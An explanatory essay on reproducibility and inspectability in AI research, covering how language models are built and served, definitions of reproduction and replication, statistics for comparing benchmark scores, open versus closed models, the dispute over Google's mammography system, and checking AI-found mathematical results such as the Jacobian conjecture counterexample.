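# Reproducibility and inspectability as requirements for AI research and systems

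## What reproducibility and inspectability mean

Reproducibility in AI research is the ability of other people to repeat a study and get the same result. Inspectability is the degree to which outsiders can examine an AI system, how its developer built it, and the evidence about it. Some researchers and policymakers regard both as conditions for believing an AI result or relying on an AI system. Many developers meet these conditions only in part, citing security, safety or commercial reasons. The materials a developer could release, and their usefulness to outsiders, depend on how a language model is built.

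### The parts of a language model and its service

A large language model is a program that reads text and computes the probability of each token that could come next. A token is a word or a fragment of one. The computation uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer's training code sets automatically. The code feeds the model text, compares its prediction with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the weights slightly so that the prediction would have been better. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens.

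*Introducing Olmicro*, published by the American research institute Ai2 on 30 November 2026, gives an idea of the scale of training small models. It announced five models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion weights. Pretraining, the first phase, used between 423 billion and 5.07 trillion tokens, depending on the model. A second phase added 100 billion tokens of more carefully chosen text, and a third added another 100 billion to extend the length of text the models can handle. Pretraining takes about a day on one machine with eight Nvidia processors for the smallest model, and about a week on sixteen such machines for the largest.

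A trained model depends on the hyperparameters, random seed, and hardware and software versions used in training, as well as on the text. Hyperparameters are settings that the developer fixes before the run, such as how large each adjustment to the weights may be. A random seed is the starting number for the computer's random-number generator, which typically supplies the initial weights and shuffles the data. Hardware and software versions can change how the machine rounds its arithmetic.

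During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at one moment. Ai2 published 1,707 of them so that researchers can see when an ability first appears or restart training from a chosen point. *SwaFlow* (2026), which documents a suite of experimental language models, describes a release that includes 386 full training states, from which anyone can resume a run, and the order of the training data. With that order and the released code, an outsider can regenerate the text used in any training step.

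After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it in further stages. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists three for its model: supervised finetuning, which trains on example answers; direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer; and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. Each stage has its own data and settings and produces its own checkpoint, and the last checkpoint contains the final weights.

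The public rarely uses a model's weights directly. When someone types a question into ChatGPT, OpenAI's software adds a system prompt before it, containing instructions that the user usually cannot see. The software may also add web search results or notes from earlier conversations. The model then computes probabilities for the next token, and a sampling procedure picks one, repeating this for each token in the answer. Settings control how often it picks a token other than the most likely one. The software may also use tools such as a calculator, and filters may block or change the answer before the user sees it.

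Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that an outsider cannot tell which of these parts produced a given behaviour. A system with a calculator attached does better at arithmetic than the model alone, and a user who sees only the answers might credit the model. The company can also change the parts without announcing it. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of recognising prime numbers on which GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's performance varied by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions.

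A complete disclosure would cover the training data and its order, code, hyperparameters, seeds, hardware, checkpoints and final weights, as well as the service's system prompt, filters, tools and sampling settings. Developers can and do release some of these items without the others. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports 48 training runs whose recipes and test outputs are public but whose weights are not, so anyone who wants those models has to train them again. Most companies that publish anything release the weights without the recipe.

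### Reproduction and replication

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, awards badges to papers whose results other people have confirmed, and many computing researchers use its definitions. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) counts a result as reproduced when "an independent group can obtain the same result using the author's own artifacts", meaning the code, data and documentation that let others rerun the study. It counts a result as replicated when the group obtains it "using artifacts which they develop completely independently". In AI, reproducing a result therefore means repeating the study with the original code, data and model, while replicating it means testing the same claim with independently built code, data or models.

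A successful reproduction shows that the published materials produce the published numbers. It also repeats any mistake in those materials. Replication can expose the mistake, but a failed replication doesn't show which of the two teams went wrong. Barba (2018), in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, recounts the view of the statistician David Donoho and colleagues that such a discrepancy can be settled only if both teams have kept their code and data in a state that allows a line-by-line comparison. On this view, replication depends on reproduction when results disagree.

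Older papers and papers from other fields sometimes reverse the meanings of "reproducibility" and "replication". Barba traces the phrase "reproducible research" to the Stanford geophysicist Jon Claerbout, who from about 1990 required his students to leave their theses in a state where a colleague could regenerate every figure with a single command. Judging reproducibility in this sense needs no expertise; *Reproducibility vs. Replicability* (Plesser, 2018) quotes Claerbout's remark that "a clerk can do it". In analytical chemistry, by contrast, reproducibility is the agreement between measurements by different staff in different laboratories, which is much closer to what Claerbout's followers call replication. A federation of American biology societies adopted the chemists' usage in 2016. Political scientists and economists mostly use "replication" for both. The ACM swapped its two definitions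 in 2020, so a computing paper from 2018 and one from 2022 may both follow the standard usage of their time and still mean opposite things by the same word.

Studies of commercial AI models are hard to classify even under the settled definitions. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to rerun published experiments that had used OpenAI's models. They had the original code, which suggests reproduction. But OpenAI may have changed the models since, so they could not be sure the set-up was the same. Nor was it clearly replication, since nobody had built anything independently. They ended up using the two terms interchangeably.

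### Three objects of inspection

People can demand openness about a research result, a model or a company's practices. One recent release involves all three. On 24 October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro with benchmark scores and promised to publish the weights by 4 November.

Maier (2026) wrote in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside the company could check the model's scores until the weights came out. That is a little too strong, since outsiders could already test the model through Moonshot's own service. But they would have been testing the service, with no fixed copy of the model to return to if their numbers disagreed with Moonshot's.

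Researchers could inspect the model itself once Moonshot released the weights, which TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November. Anyone with the weights can see the full set of probabilities behind each answer and study the model's internal calculations. Michaelov and colleagues sort research questions by the kind of access they require. Text output from a closed service is enough to prove that a behaviour exists, but it is useless for studying a model's internal mechanisms. Some of those studies need the training data or code as well as the weights.

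Practices are harder to inspect. Moonshot also said that before release it had measured, and deliberately reduced, the model's ability to write working exploits, programs that take advantage of a security flaw. Anyone with the weights can test how well the released model writes exploits, but they can't tell from the weights which tests the company ran, how capable the earlier version was, or who decided that the reduction was enough. To find out, an outsider would need internal documents, interviews with staff, or access to the unreleased version.

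### From closed to fully open

Outsiders can use a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT models, only through the developer's website or programming interface. They send text and receive a response, but the company does not reveal the procedure that produces the response.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, whether or not the developer publishes the training data and code. Kimi K3.1 Pro is currently the leading one. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download page lists 2.8 trillion weights, about a thousand times as many as the largest Olmicro model has, so running it takes far more than a personal computer. Moonshot releases it under the company's own licence. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models take to match scores that closed models have already reached, and put Kimi K3.1 Pro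 93 days behind on 3 December 2026.

A model's weights reveal little about how its developer made them. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, scored 41 model releases on 24 kinds of information about pretraining. The 27 open-weight releases averaged 5.19 out of 24, while the 14 that also opened their data and code averaged 16.07. All 14 met the criteria for replicable data and for access to the training code, and none of the 27 met either. Part of the gap arises because Islam and Zaman used access to data and code to sort the releases, but an average of 5.19 out of 24 is still low. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) similarly found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the account of the data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires.

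A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, training code and usually its checkpoints. A current example is Apertus 1.5, from the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the supercomputing centre CSCS, which has versions with 8 and 70 billion weights. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) list public repositories for each stage of training and add a category that other developers rarely mention, open values, meaning a published charter of the principles that guide the model's behaviour. Access to the finished models is still somewhat restricted, because the download page records the user's agreement to an acceptable-use policy. Xu and colleagues concede that fully open models still trail open-weight ones in capability.

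Many releases fall between these categories. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) treats openness as a spectrum and gives Nvidia's Nemotron models as the prime example, since Nvidia releases much of their data but not all of it.

### Publication and restricted disclosure

Who can see the material is a separate question from what the developer shows. Academic publishing has long allowed both confidential review and public release. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020) offers one badge that a paper can earn if reviewers check that its artefacts are complete and that the code runs, even if the public never sees them. A different badge requires authors to place artefacts in a permanent public archive. For the first badge, authors may leave out proprietary pieces, provided they supply stand-ins for proprietary data.

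An AI company can also open its files to a regulator or to an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company with access to non-public systems and documents. They may see unreleased models and internal test results that a public download would not include. Everyone else depends on the evaluator's report, which may be redacted at the company's request. A few vetted people may therefore know a closed model more thoroughly than the public knows an open-weight one.

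### How the requirement became disputed

Language models began as research artefacts. Michaelov and colleagues give the examples of BERT and T5, two Google models that other scientists studied. Products such as ChatGPT and Gemini now have hundreds of millions of users, and their developers report ever higher performance but disclose less in order to keep an advantage over competitors. Disclosure has also declined among developers who publish their models' weights. Islam and Zaman compared successive releases within model families and found that disclosure fell in 11 of 24 comparisons and rose in six. In its first Llama report, Meta named its data sources and gave their proportions, but its later reports describe the data in more general terms.

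Scientists still used the products in their research. *The benefits of open-source AI* (Blankvoort, 2026) reports that nearly a hundred papers relied on Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released in August 2021. In March 2023 OpenAI announced that it would discontinue the model. No one outside the company had a copy, so whether anyone could rerun those studies depended on OpenAI.

As models became more capable, developers had a reason for secrecy besides commercial interest. A model that can write exploits is dangerous in the wrong hands, which is why Moonshot reduced that ability before release. Mozilla reports that by September 2026 the US government had debated banning open weights and decided against it.

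The debate over reproducibility and inspectability has roughly five positions. Those who reason from scientific practice say that a claim should not be believed until others can repeat the work behind it. Advocates of open inspection argue on moral, political or safety grounds that people who live with powerful systems should not have to take the developer's word for how those systems behave, or leave control of them to a few firms. Those who favor withholding for security reasons argue that published weights and methods also reach attackers and cannot be recalled. Companies also argue that disclosure gives rivals what the companies spent heavily to develop. A fifth group would give vetted outsiders confidential access and have them report their findings, which would provide a public check on the developer without releasing the model.

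## What counts as reproducing a result about a large model

Two teams that run the same AI experiment will rarely get exactly the same output. Whether the second team has reproduced the first team's result depends on how closely the outputs must match to support the first team's claim.

### Four degrees of reproduction

The strictest standard requires the repeat to match the original bit for bit, producing the same text or, if the experiment trained a model, the same weights. A less strict standard requires the same measured score within a stated margin of error. A still less strict one requires only the same conclusion from the original code, data and model. If a paper reports that one training method beat another by 71% to 66%, a rerun that gives 69% to 65% supports the conclusion although both scores have changed. The standard least strict about matching numbers requires the same conclusion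 from independently built code, data or models, which the ACM calls replication.

Goodman, Fanelli and Ioannidis (2016), in *What does research reproducibility mean?*, reviewed how different sciences use the word and discussed the misunderstandings that arise when people treat reproducibility as a stand-in for truth. They proposed three terms, which *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications* briefly defines. A study has methods reproducibility if its authors give enough detail for others to repeat the procedure exactly. It has results reproducibility if others follow that procedure as closely as they can and get the same results, whether the outputs are identical bit for bit or only the scores match. It has inferential reproducibility if others reach the same scientific conclusion, either by reanalysing the study or by replicating it. Two teams can get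 the same result and still draw different conclusions from it. If both measure a model's score on a set of mathematics questions at 60%, one may conclude that the model can reason and the other that its training data included the questions.

In *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020), the computer scientist Odd Erik Gundersen distinguishes how closely a repeated study matches the original from how much the original authors shared. A repeat can match in its outcome (the raw output, such as the model's answer to each question), in its analysis (the scores computed from those answers) or only in its interpretation (the conclusion). The authors may have shared a written description alone, or a description with code, data or both. Checking for an identical outcome requires the original outputs, so nobody can do it when a company releases a score without the individual answers.

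Sharing more makes a result easier to repeat, but a repeat that succeeds with less shared material is stronger evidence for the claim, because its result can't be due to a quirk in code or data that the original authors did not share. Gundersen does not take this as a reason to share less. A team that has everything can replace one part at a time and check whether the conclusion still holds, which is far less work than rebuilding the whole experiment.

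Gundersen sees little value in a rerun on the same hardware and software, since the only difference is who runs it. A rerun is more useful for a commercial model, because an exact match would be good evidence that the company had not changed the model without announcing it.

### Which degree fits which claim

A benchmark score should count as reproduced if a repeat of the test gives the same score within the stated error. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, and the score is the share that a particular model, prompted and scored in a particular way, gets right. The individual answers can differ between runs because the claim is only about that share. Using newly written questions would test a broader claim about the model's ability.

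A claim that a training method works needs to be replicated, because the method is supposed to work for other people too. Gundersen cites Henderson and colleagues, who found that results varied significantly between implementations of the same algorithm. If a method works only in its inventors' code, the reason may be a detail they didn't think to report. It may also be a lucky random seed, so a replication should include several training runs.

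An explanation of why a model behaves as it does applies to one set of weights, since another model could produce the same behaviour in a different way. If researchers claim that a certain group of internal calculations performs addition, a second team needs the same weights but should use a different method, such as disabling those calculations and checking whether the model can still add. The second team needs to test other models only if the claim is about language models in general.

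Safety claims are harder to match to a single degree of reproduction. If a company says that its model cannot help a novice write a working exploit, rerunning the company's own tests confirms little beyond its numbers, because the claim also covers everything the company didn't try. Outsiders need to devise their own tests and run them on the exact version that the public will use, with the same filters. One repeatable success in getting the model to give such help refutes the claim, while many failures only make it more plausible.

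### When is a different score a failure?

Suppose a company reports that its model scored 60% on 500 questions, and an outside team runs the model and gets 57%. The standard error of a score measures how much it would typically vary if the tester drew a different set of questions of the same kind. For a proportion *p* and *n* questions, it is √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*), which here is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points. A 95% range extends about two standard errors either side of the score, so the company's result is compatible with scores from about 56% to 64%.

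If the outside team drew its own 500 questions, its score also has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The standard error of the difference is then √(2.2² + 2.2²), or about 3.1 points. Chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed 3 points about one time in three. The gap therefore doesn't show that the scores really differ, but it doesn't show that they agree either, since the data are also compatible with a real drop of 9 points.

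If both runs used the same 500 questions, the standard error of 3.1 points is too large. A hard question is hard in both runs, so the luck of drawing hard or easy questions mostly cancels out. The right method is a paired comparison, which counts the questions that only one run got right. The company's run got 300 right and the outside run got 285. Suppose 60 questions were right only in the company's run and 45 only in the outside run. The standard error of the difference is then about √(60 + 45)/500, or 2.0 points, so a 3-point gap could still easily be due to chance.

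But the same two scores could arise if 30 questions were answered correctly only in the company's run and 15 only in the outside run. The standard error then falls to 1.3 points, and chance would produce such a gap less than one time in twenty. Something has probably changed, perhaps the prompt, the scoring code or the model. The headline scores of 60% and 57% are not enough to distinguish the two cases.

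Repeated runs can settle the uncertain case. With 105 questions on which the runs disagree, random sampling of answers moves a single run's score by about 1.4 points. If each side runs the model ten times on the same questions and averages the scores, the standard error of the difference drops to about 0.6 points. A 3-point gap between the averages would then be more than four standard errors, and the outside team could say with confidence that it had failed to reproduce the score. If the averages were 58.6% and 58.4%, the original gap was luck. Repeats help much less in estimating how well the model would do on other questions of the same kind. Ten runs reduce the standard error of that estimate from 2.2 points to 1.7, and more runs could not take it much below 1.6, because there are still only 500 questions.

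Angermeir and colleagues used repeated runs to test whether published experiments on OpenAI's models could be reproduced. They estimated a 95% interval from each set of reruns and counted a reproduction as likely if the originally reported value fell inside it. They could not calculate beforehand how many runs each experiment needed, because noise varies between models and tasks.

Unreported runs from the original study also matter. The National Academies' *Conceptualizing, Measuring, and Studying Reproducibility* (2016) recounts that C. Glenn Begley told the lead scientist of a cancer study that Begley's team had redone an experiment 50 times without getting the published result. The scientist replied that the original lab had done it six times, got the result once, and published it because it made the best story. In the benchmark example, a company that ran its model six times and reported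 only the best score would be reporting a real score, but one that overstated the average by nearly 2 points.

### Why outsiders rarely retrain a large model

Fully reproducing a claim about training would mean training the model again. Ai2's largest Olmicro model took about a week to train on 128 processors. The computation required is roughly proportional to the number of weights the model uses per token times the number of tokens, so a model that used a hundred times as many weights per token, trained on the same amount of text, would take nearly two years on the same processors. Few groups outside the large companies have thousands of processors to spare for repeating others' work.

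More processors cannot make up for missing data, code and settings. In *The cost of reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, Snelleman, Hoos and Gundersen (2026) scored 918 academic papers on how much work the gaps in their documentation would cause for someone repeating them. Gaps in code would cause the most work. They estimate that about 71% of the empirical studies published their code, and 6.72% of the links to code were empty or broken within about three years. They also compared their scores with the results of 22 earlier reproduction attempts, each limited to 40 working hours. As one would expect, attempts succeeded less often where code and settings were poorly documented, though the correlations were moderate and the sample was small.

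Rare equipment made results hard to reproduce long before AI. Snelleman and colleagues retell how Christiaan Huygens observed water behaving strangely in a vacuum in the 17th century. Only two machines capable of the experiment existed, and Robert Boyle could not get the effect from Huygens's written account, so Huygens had to come and show it in person.

Researchers who can't retrain a large model can still test parts of the claim, for example by applying the same method to a much smaller model. A model the size of the smallest Olmicro can be trained on one machine. A small run can expose a method that fails outright, but a successful one leaves the original claim partly untested, because a method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one.

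A second option is to replay part of the original run. If a release includes full training states and the order of the data, as SwaFlow's does, an outsider can load one state, train for a few hundred steps and compare the result with the developer's next saved state. Replaying randomly chosen parts of the run makes it hard for a developer to publish a recipe that differs from the one it used. How closely the results can match depends on whether the machines round their arithmetic in the same way.

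Replay also helps with agents, which are models that repeatedly choose an action, such as a web search, and read the result before choosing again. One different token early on can lead to a different search and a different outcome. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) points out that a fixed random seed cannot keep a webpage from changing, and suggests recording what each tool returned and feeding it back in during replay. However, the recording has no result for an action that the model did not take the first time.

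The easiest substitute is to rerun the evaluation on fixed weights. This can test claims about what a finished model does, but not claims about how the developer produced it. An outsider can keep a copy of an open-weight model, but has to trust the company's version label for a closed one. OpenAI says that a model version with a fixed label will not change in ways that affect its output, but Angermeir and colleagues note that nobody has shown how far this holds in practice.

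### Checking the output instead of repeating the process

Some results don't need to be repeated, because anyone can check the model's output directly. On 20 July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced on X that the Jacobian conjecture was false. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that he thanked Anthropic's model Claude Fable for working on the problem.

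The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another of the same length using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks space near each point. According to the conjecture, if that determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. The counterexample takes three numbers *x*, *y* and *z* and returns these three:

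- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, so it meets the condition. But it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so no map can undo it, because that map would have to send one point back to three. A reader can check this by hand. For example, at the second point 1 + *xy* is −1/2, and the first formula gives −13/16 + 9/16, which is −1/4.

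The post announcing the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture had links to an online calculator but no accompanying paper (Hammersley, 2026, *Frontier models, transparency and trust*). The post was enough for other mathematicians to confirm the counterexample within a day. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) also verified it in the proof checker Isabelle, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. The paper extended the result to every dimension above three and left the two-dimensional case open.

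None of this required access to Fable or explained how Fable found the map. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, Terence Tao calculated that about 1,300 coefficients of the determinant had to vanish, while a general polynomial of degree seven, the degree of the map, has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so a blind search would have been very unlikely to succeed. Tao then explained the map using the ways to split a cubic polynomial into a linear and a quadratic factor, of which there are usually three. This shows why the counterexample works, but mathematicians reconstructed the explanation afterwards, and Fable may have found the map another way.

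In *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation*, the forum user SonOfLilit wrote that many people had asked for Fable's reasoning but nobody had published it. SonOfLilit gave the answer to one copy of Fable, had it write hints, and let a second copy work from them. A successful run shows reasoning that the model can produce with help, which is weak evidence about how it originally reached the answer.

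Proof checkers matter more for long proofs, which are harder to check by hand. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, produced by a model it had not made public. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that many come with proofs in Lean, a proof checker. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share with complete Lean proofs at 42%. One of these proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8.

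Lean guarantees that the proof establishes the statement as written in Lean. A person must still read the statement and confirm that it expresses the original problem. This is easy for the zeta function, because the statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues found that nobody had yet confirmed that the statements in the collection as a whole matched the original problems.

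A valid proof does not show how many failures came before it. OpenAI did publish the number of problems it had tried, and Leech and colleagues put the results at 372 out of about 4,000. By OpenAI's count, 63% of the 372 are full solutions, so about 6% of the problems tried were fully solved. OpenAI says that an average result took computation equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. If each failed problem used as much computation as each successful one, including the failures would make the computation per result more than ten times higher.

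A proof checker also cannot determine who deserves credit. For the Jacobian counterexample, credit could go to Mathew for the question, to Alpöge for putting it to the model, to Anthropic for building the model, or to the earlier mathematicians whose ideas the model had learned. The stated contribution of the paper on the zeta function is making two existing methods work together. To divide the credit, historians would need the prompts and the model's working, but OpenAI published prompts and short summaries of the reasoning for only ten of its results.

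Testing a claim that an AI system can solve open problems takes more than checking that a particular theorem is true. Outsiders would have to give the same model new problems and count its failures as well as its successes. When OpenAI published the proofs in October, it was still preparing to release the model that had found them.

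## The scientific case for reproducible AI research

Most AI results are measurements, such as test scores or error rates. Unlike a finished proof, which anyone can check, a reported number does not show whether the measurement behind it was sound. Advocates of reproducible AI research draw on an argument much older than AI, that such results count as scientific knowledge only if other people can test them.

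### Why scientists want others to check

Karl Popper, a philosopher of science writing in the 1930s, held that a scientific statement is objective if other people can test it, however strongly its author believes it. A single event that nobody can reproduce cannot refute a theory, because it may have been a coincidence. Popper thought that no serious physicist would try to publish an effect they had seen as a discovery if they could not tell others how to produce it.

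Popper required that a test be repeatable, not that somebody had already repeated it. One of his examples was the claim that a family of white ravens lives in the New York zoo, which would refute the statement that all ravens are black. Anyone could check the claim by going to the zoo. If the birds had died before a visitor arrived, the visitor would have to rely on witnesses and documents.

Robert Boyle had a related problem around 1660. He studied air by pumping it out of a glass vessel, and few other people owned a pump. Shapin (1984), in *Pump and Circumstance*, describes how Boyle performed experiments in front of an audience and named the professors who had watched the most important ones. He compared them to witnesses in a murder trial, where it took two to convict. He also published instructions so that others could build a pump and repeat his experiments. For everyone else, he wrote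 long reports with engravings of the apparatus and accounts of failed experiments, so that readers could picture the scene and judge it almost as if they had been present. Shapin calls this use of reports "virtual witnessing".

Very few people repeated Boyle's air-pump experiments. Shapin lists about seven pumps in the decade after the invention, and Boyle wrote some years later that he had heard of only one or two that other people had got to work. Most people had to rely on the written reports. Training a large language model is about as far out of most researchers' reach as an air pump was then. Boyle's example suggests that a group with rare equipment should publish more detail than usual, including what went wrong.

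Boyle published the faults of his air pump, so critics could examine them. *Seeing and Believing* (Shapin and Schaffer, 1985) recounts that the philosopher Thomas Hobbes attacked the experiments by arguing that the pump leaked and that the vessel was always full. Readers could judge this objection for themselves because Boyle had described how he sealed the pump and where air got in.

By the 20th century these habits had become professional norms, which the sociologist Robert Merton set out in *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942). Under one of these norms, findings belong to the scientific community, and the discoverer keeps only the recognition. Secrecy is the opposite of this norm. Another norm, organised scepticism, requires scientists to suspend judgement until they have examined the evidence. Merton believed that fraud was almost absent from science. He saw no sign that scientists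 were more honest than other people, so he attributed this to the scrutiny of fellow experts. His belief about fraud looks too optimistic today, but if scrutiny keeps scientists honest, there should be more false claims where nobody can check them.

Scrutiny also catches honest mistakes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge*, the 19th-century philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce valued doubt and criticism as means to knowledge and thought that only a community could reach the truth. The contemporary philosopher Helen Longino argues that evidence supports a claim only in combination with background assumptions, and that people who share an assumption rarely notice it, so they need critics who don't share it. Longino therefore calls a community objective to the extent that it has places to publish criticism, changes its views in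 response, judges by public standards and gives qualified critics equal standing. When a company publishes an AI model's test score but not the model's answers, critics who doubt the score have no way to show where it went wrong.

### The dispute over Google's breast-cancer system

In 2020 the journal *Nature* published a debate over whether a paper by Google researchers met these standards. Scott Mayer McKinney and colleagues had reported that their AI system outperformed radiologists in some settings at screening mammograms for breast cancer. They did not release the code, which they said had "a large number of dependencies on internal tooling, infrastructure and hardware". They said the written description was detailed enough for others to replicate the work with publicly available software.

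In *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence* (2020), Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues found that the original paper did not describe its system in enough detail to reproduce it. The system combined three neural networks, and for two of them the paper omitted the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment to the weights may be, and the number of passes through the training data. It also omitted the settings for data augmentation, the random changes made to training images to make the training data more varied. These settings can considerably affect performance. Haibe-Kains and colleagues concluded that without the code and these details the paper amounted to the "promotion of a closed technology".

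They also suggested ways around the obstacles. Google could publish the code even if it would not run elsewhere, along with small artificial examples showing how to process new data. If the patients' images had to stay private, it could release the model's prediction and the correct label for each case. Failing that, a few independent investigators could examine the data and verify the analysis.

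In a reply printed alongside, the Google team conceded that the settings were missing and supplied them in an addendum, with more detail on augmentation. The team pointed out that any researcher could apply for access to its largest data source, a British database that Google had helped to fund, and that another group had already published results from it. An American hospital system had shared the other dataset after an ethics review, and Google had no right to pass it on. Much of the system was built on software Google had already released. The rest of the code moved data around and coordinated Google's own computers, and the team considered it "of scant scientific value" to outsiders.

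The team also declined to release the trained model. Regulators commonly treat such software as a medical device, and someone might use it on patients without approval. Attackers might also be able to use the model's weights to extract information about the patients in the training data. The team added that medical technology has to remain commercially sustainable.

The addendum shows that the critics were right to call the original description incomplete. The team had sincerely thought it sufficient, but it lacked settings needed to retrain the networks. Authors already know the missing details, so they can easily overlook such gaps. The team's judgement of the unreleased code is open to the same doubt. The code may well have had little scientific value, but only people inside Google could tell. The reply is stronger on the American data and the danger of circulating an unapproved medical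 device. It did not address the suggestion of releasing predictions and labels, which would have let outsiders recalculate the error rates without the images, code or weights.

### What a researcher can learn from a closed model

McKinney and colleagues studied a system they built themselves. Many researchers now study a company's model, or use one as an instrument, without knowing how the company made it. In March 2026, Michaelov and colleagues worked out which conclusions such research can support. They describe three problems.

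The first is what they call the versioning problem. A result about a model is useful later only if the model's name still refers to the same system. Companies change which version users get by default, sometimes adapt answers to a user's earlier conversations, and retire old models. Both versions of GPT-3.5 in the prime-number test described earlier are gone, so anyone who doubts that result can't check it, like Popper's visitor to the zoo. A company could solve the problem by letting researchers choose an exact version, keeping that version available for years, and giving some assurance that it had not changed. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no company that did all three.

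Lars Vilhuber, who checks data and code for the American Economic Association's journals, tried to rerun a small program, from a 2023 economics paper, that asked GPT-4 to list AI's social harms. *Reproducibility in an AI World* (Vilhuber 2024) reports that the program failed first because it required a typed password, and then because OpenAI had changed the commands for reaching its models. When he got it to run, it produced a different list. Both lists had twenty items and began with lost jobs and the concentration of wealth, so a loose conclusion might still hold. But the two lists alone are not enough to tell whether the model had changed or had merely sampled different words. Vilhuber thinks AI makes the usual difficulties worse but is not a special case, since the first two failures could happen with any online software.

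The credit assignment problem, which the calculator example illustrated, is that outsiders cannot tell which part of a product produced its answers. This makes comparisons hard to interpret, since even small changes in a prompt can change a model's answers a good deal. If one company's chatbot gives better legal advice than another's, the reason may be a better model or a better system prompt. A researcher could still compare the products as a whole, provided neither changed during the study, but could not say why one did better.

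Michaelov and colleagues call the last difficulty the information restriction problem. Some research questions can't be answered from a model's text output alone. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's predictions fit the physical world, and gives it a story about a camper who forgot her pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead. Leaves would work and water would not, though the model's first choice may be something else. With the weights, the researcher can check whether the model gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water". With a closed model, the researcher can only ask which is more sensible, and that tests the model's ability to answer such questions rather than its predictions. Asking tends to favour larger and more heavily finetuned models, so it could make closed products look better than they are.

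The same problem affects higher-stakes uses. A doctor would want to know how confident a model is in a diagnosis. A model can output "90% sure", but nothing guarantees that this figure matches the probability the model computed for its answer.

Michaelov and colleagues summarise what follows for different kinds of research:

| Research goal | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
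|---|---|---|
| Show that some system can do a task | Yes | Yes |
| Produce possible solutions that others can check | Yes | Yes |
| Measure how a model behaves | Only if the version stays fixed | Yes |
| Compare models | Only if the version stays fixed and outsiders can separate the model from the rest of the product | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from a model's outputs | Only if, in addition, the company supplies the missing information | Yes |
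| Explain behaviour from a model's internal calculations | No | Sometimes, but it may also take training data or code |

The "only if" entries are possible in principle, but no company currently meets the conditions. The paper also accepts a good use of closed models that the table leaves out. Researchers who study how AI affects people should study the products people use, many of which are closed.

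One objection is that the best models are closed. Michaelov and colleagues answer that a researcher shouldn't choose a closed model for its reported scores, since those scores have the same problems. This goes a little far, because a closed model's high score still shows that some system can reach that level, as their own table allows, and a chemist who only wants candidate molecules to test has good reason to use the strongest model available. For research about models, the objection is also weaker now that the gap between open and closed models has shrunk to about three months, by Raschka's estimate.

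If the test questions were in a model's training data, a high score may reflect memorization, and a researcher who has only the weights usually can't find out whether they were. For this reason, Michaelov and colleagues prefer fully open models where possible.

In psychology, McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026), in *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, also urge researchers to prioritise open models and to standardise how they report using them. A closed commercial model could mislead a psychologist who follows people through a year of therapy and has the model rate their diary entries for sadness. If the company updates the model in June and the new version gives lower ratings, the patients will seem to improve in June. With a saved copy of an open-weight model, the psychologist could rate all the entries again under the same conditions.

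### When repetition is the wrong test

Some philosophers think that scientists expect too much from repeating studies. Sabina Leonelli argues that repeatability cannot be a general measure of good research, because fields differ in how far researchers can control the conditions. A laboratory physicist can usually set up an experiment again, but an anthropologist cannot repeat a year in a village, and a second anthropologist would notice different things. Leonelli thinks readers should judge such work by how well the researchers documented what they did and why.

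A good deal of AI research cannot be repeated because what it studied has changed. For example, nobody can repeat a study of how students used ChatGPT in its first months, since both the product and the students are different now. A laboratory test of a model should still be repeatable, because a computer can copy the model's weights exactly. When nobody can repeat such a test, the reason is usually that a company has chosen to withdraw or withhold the model.

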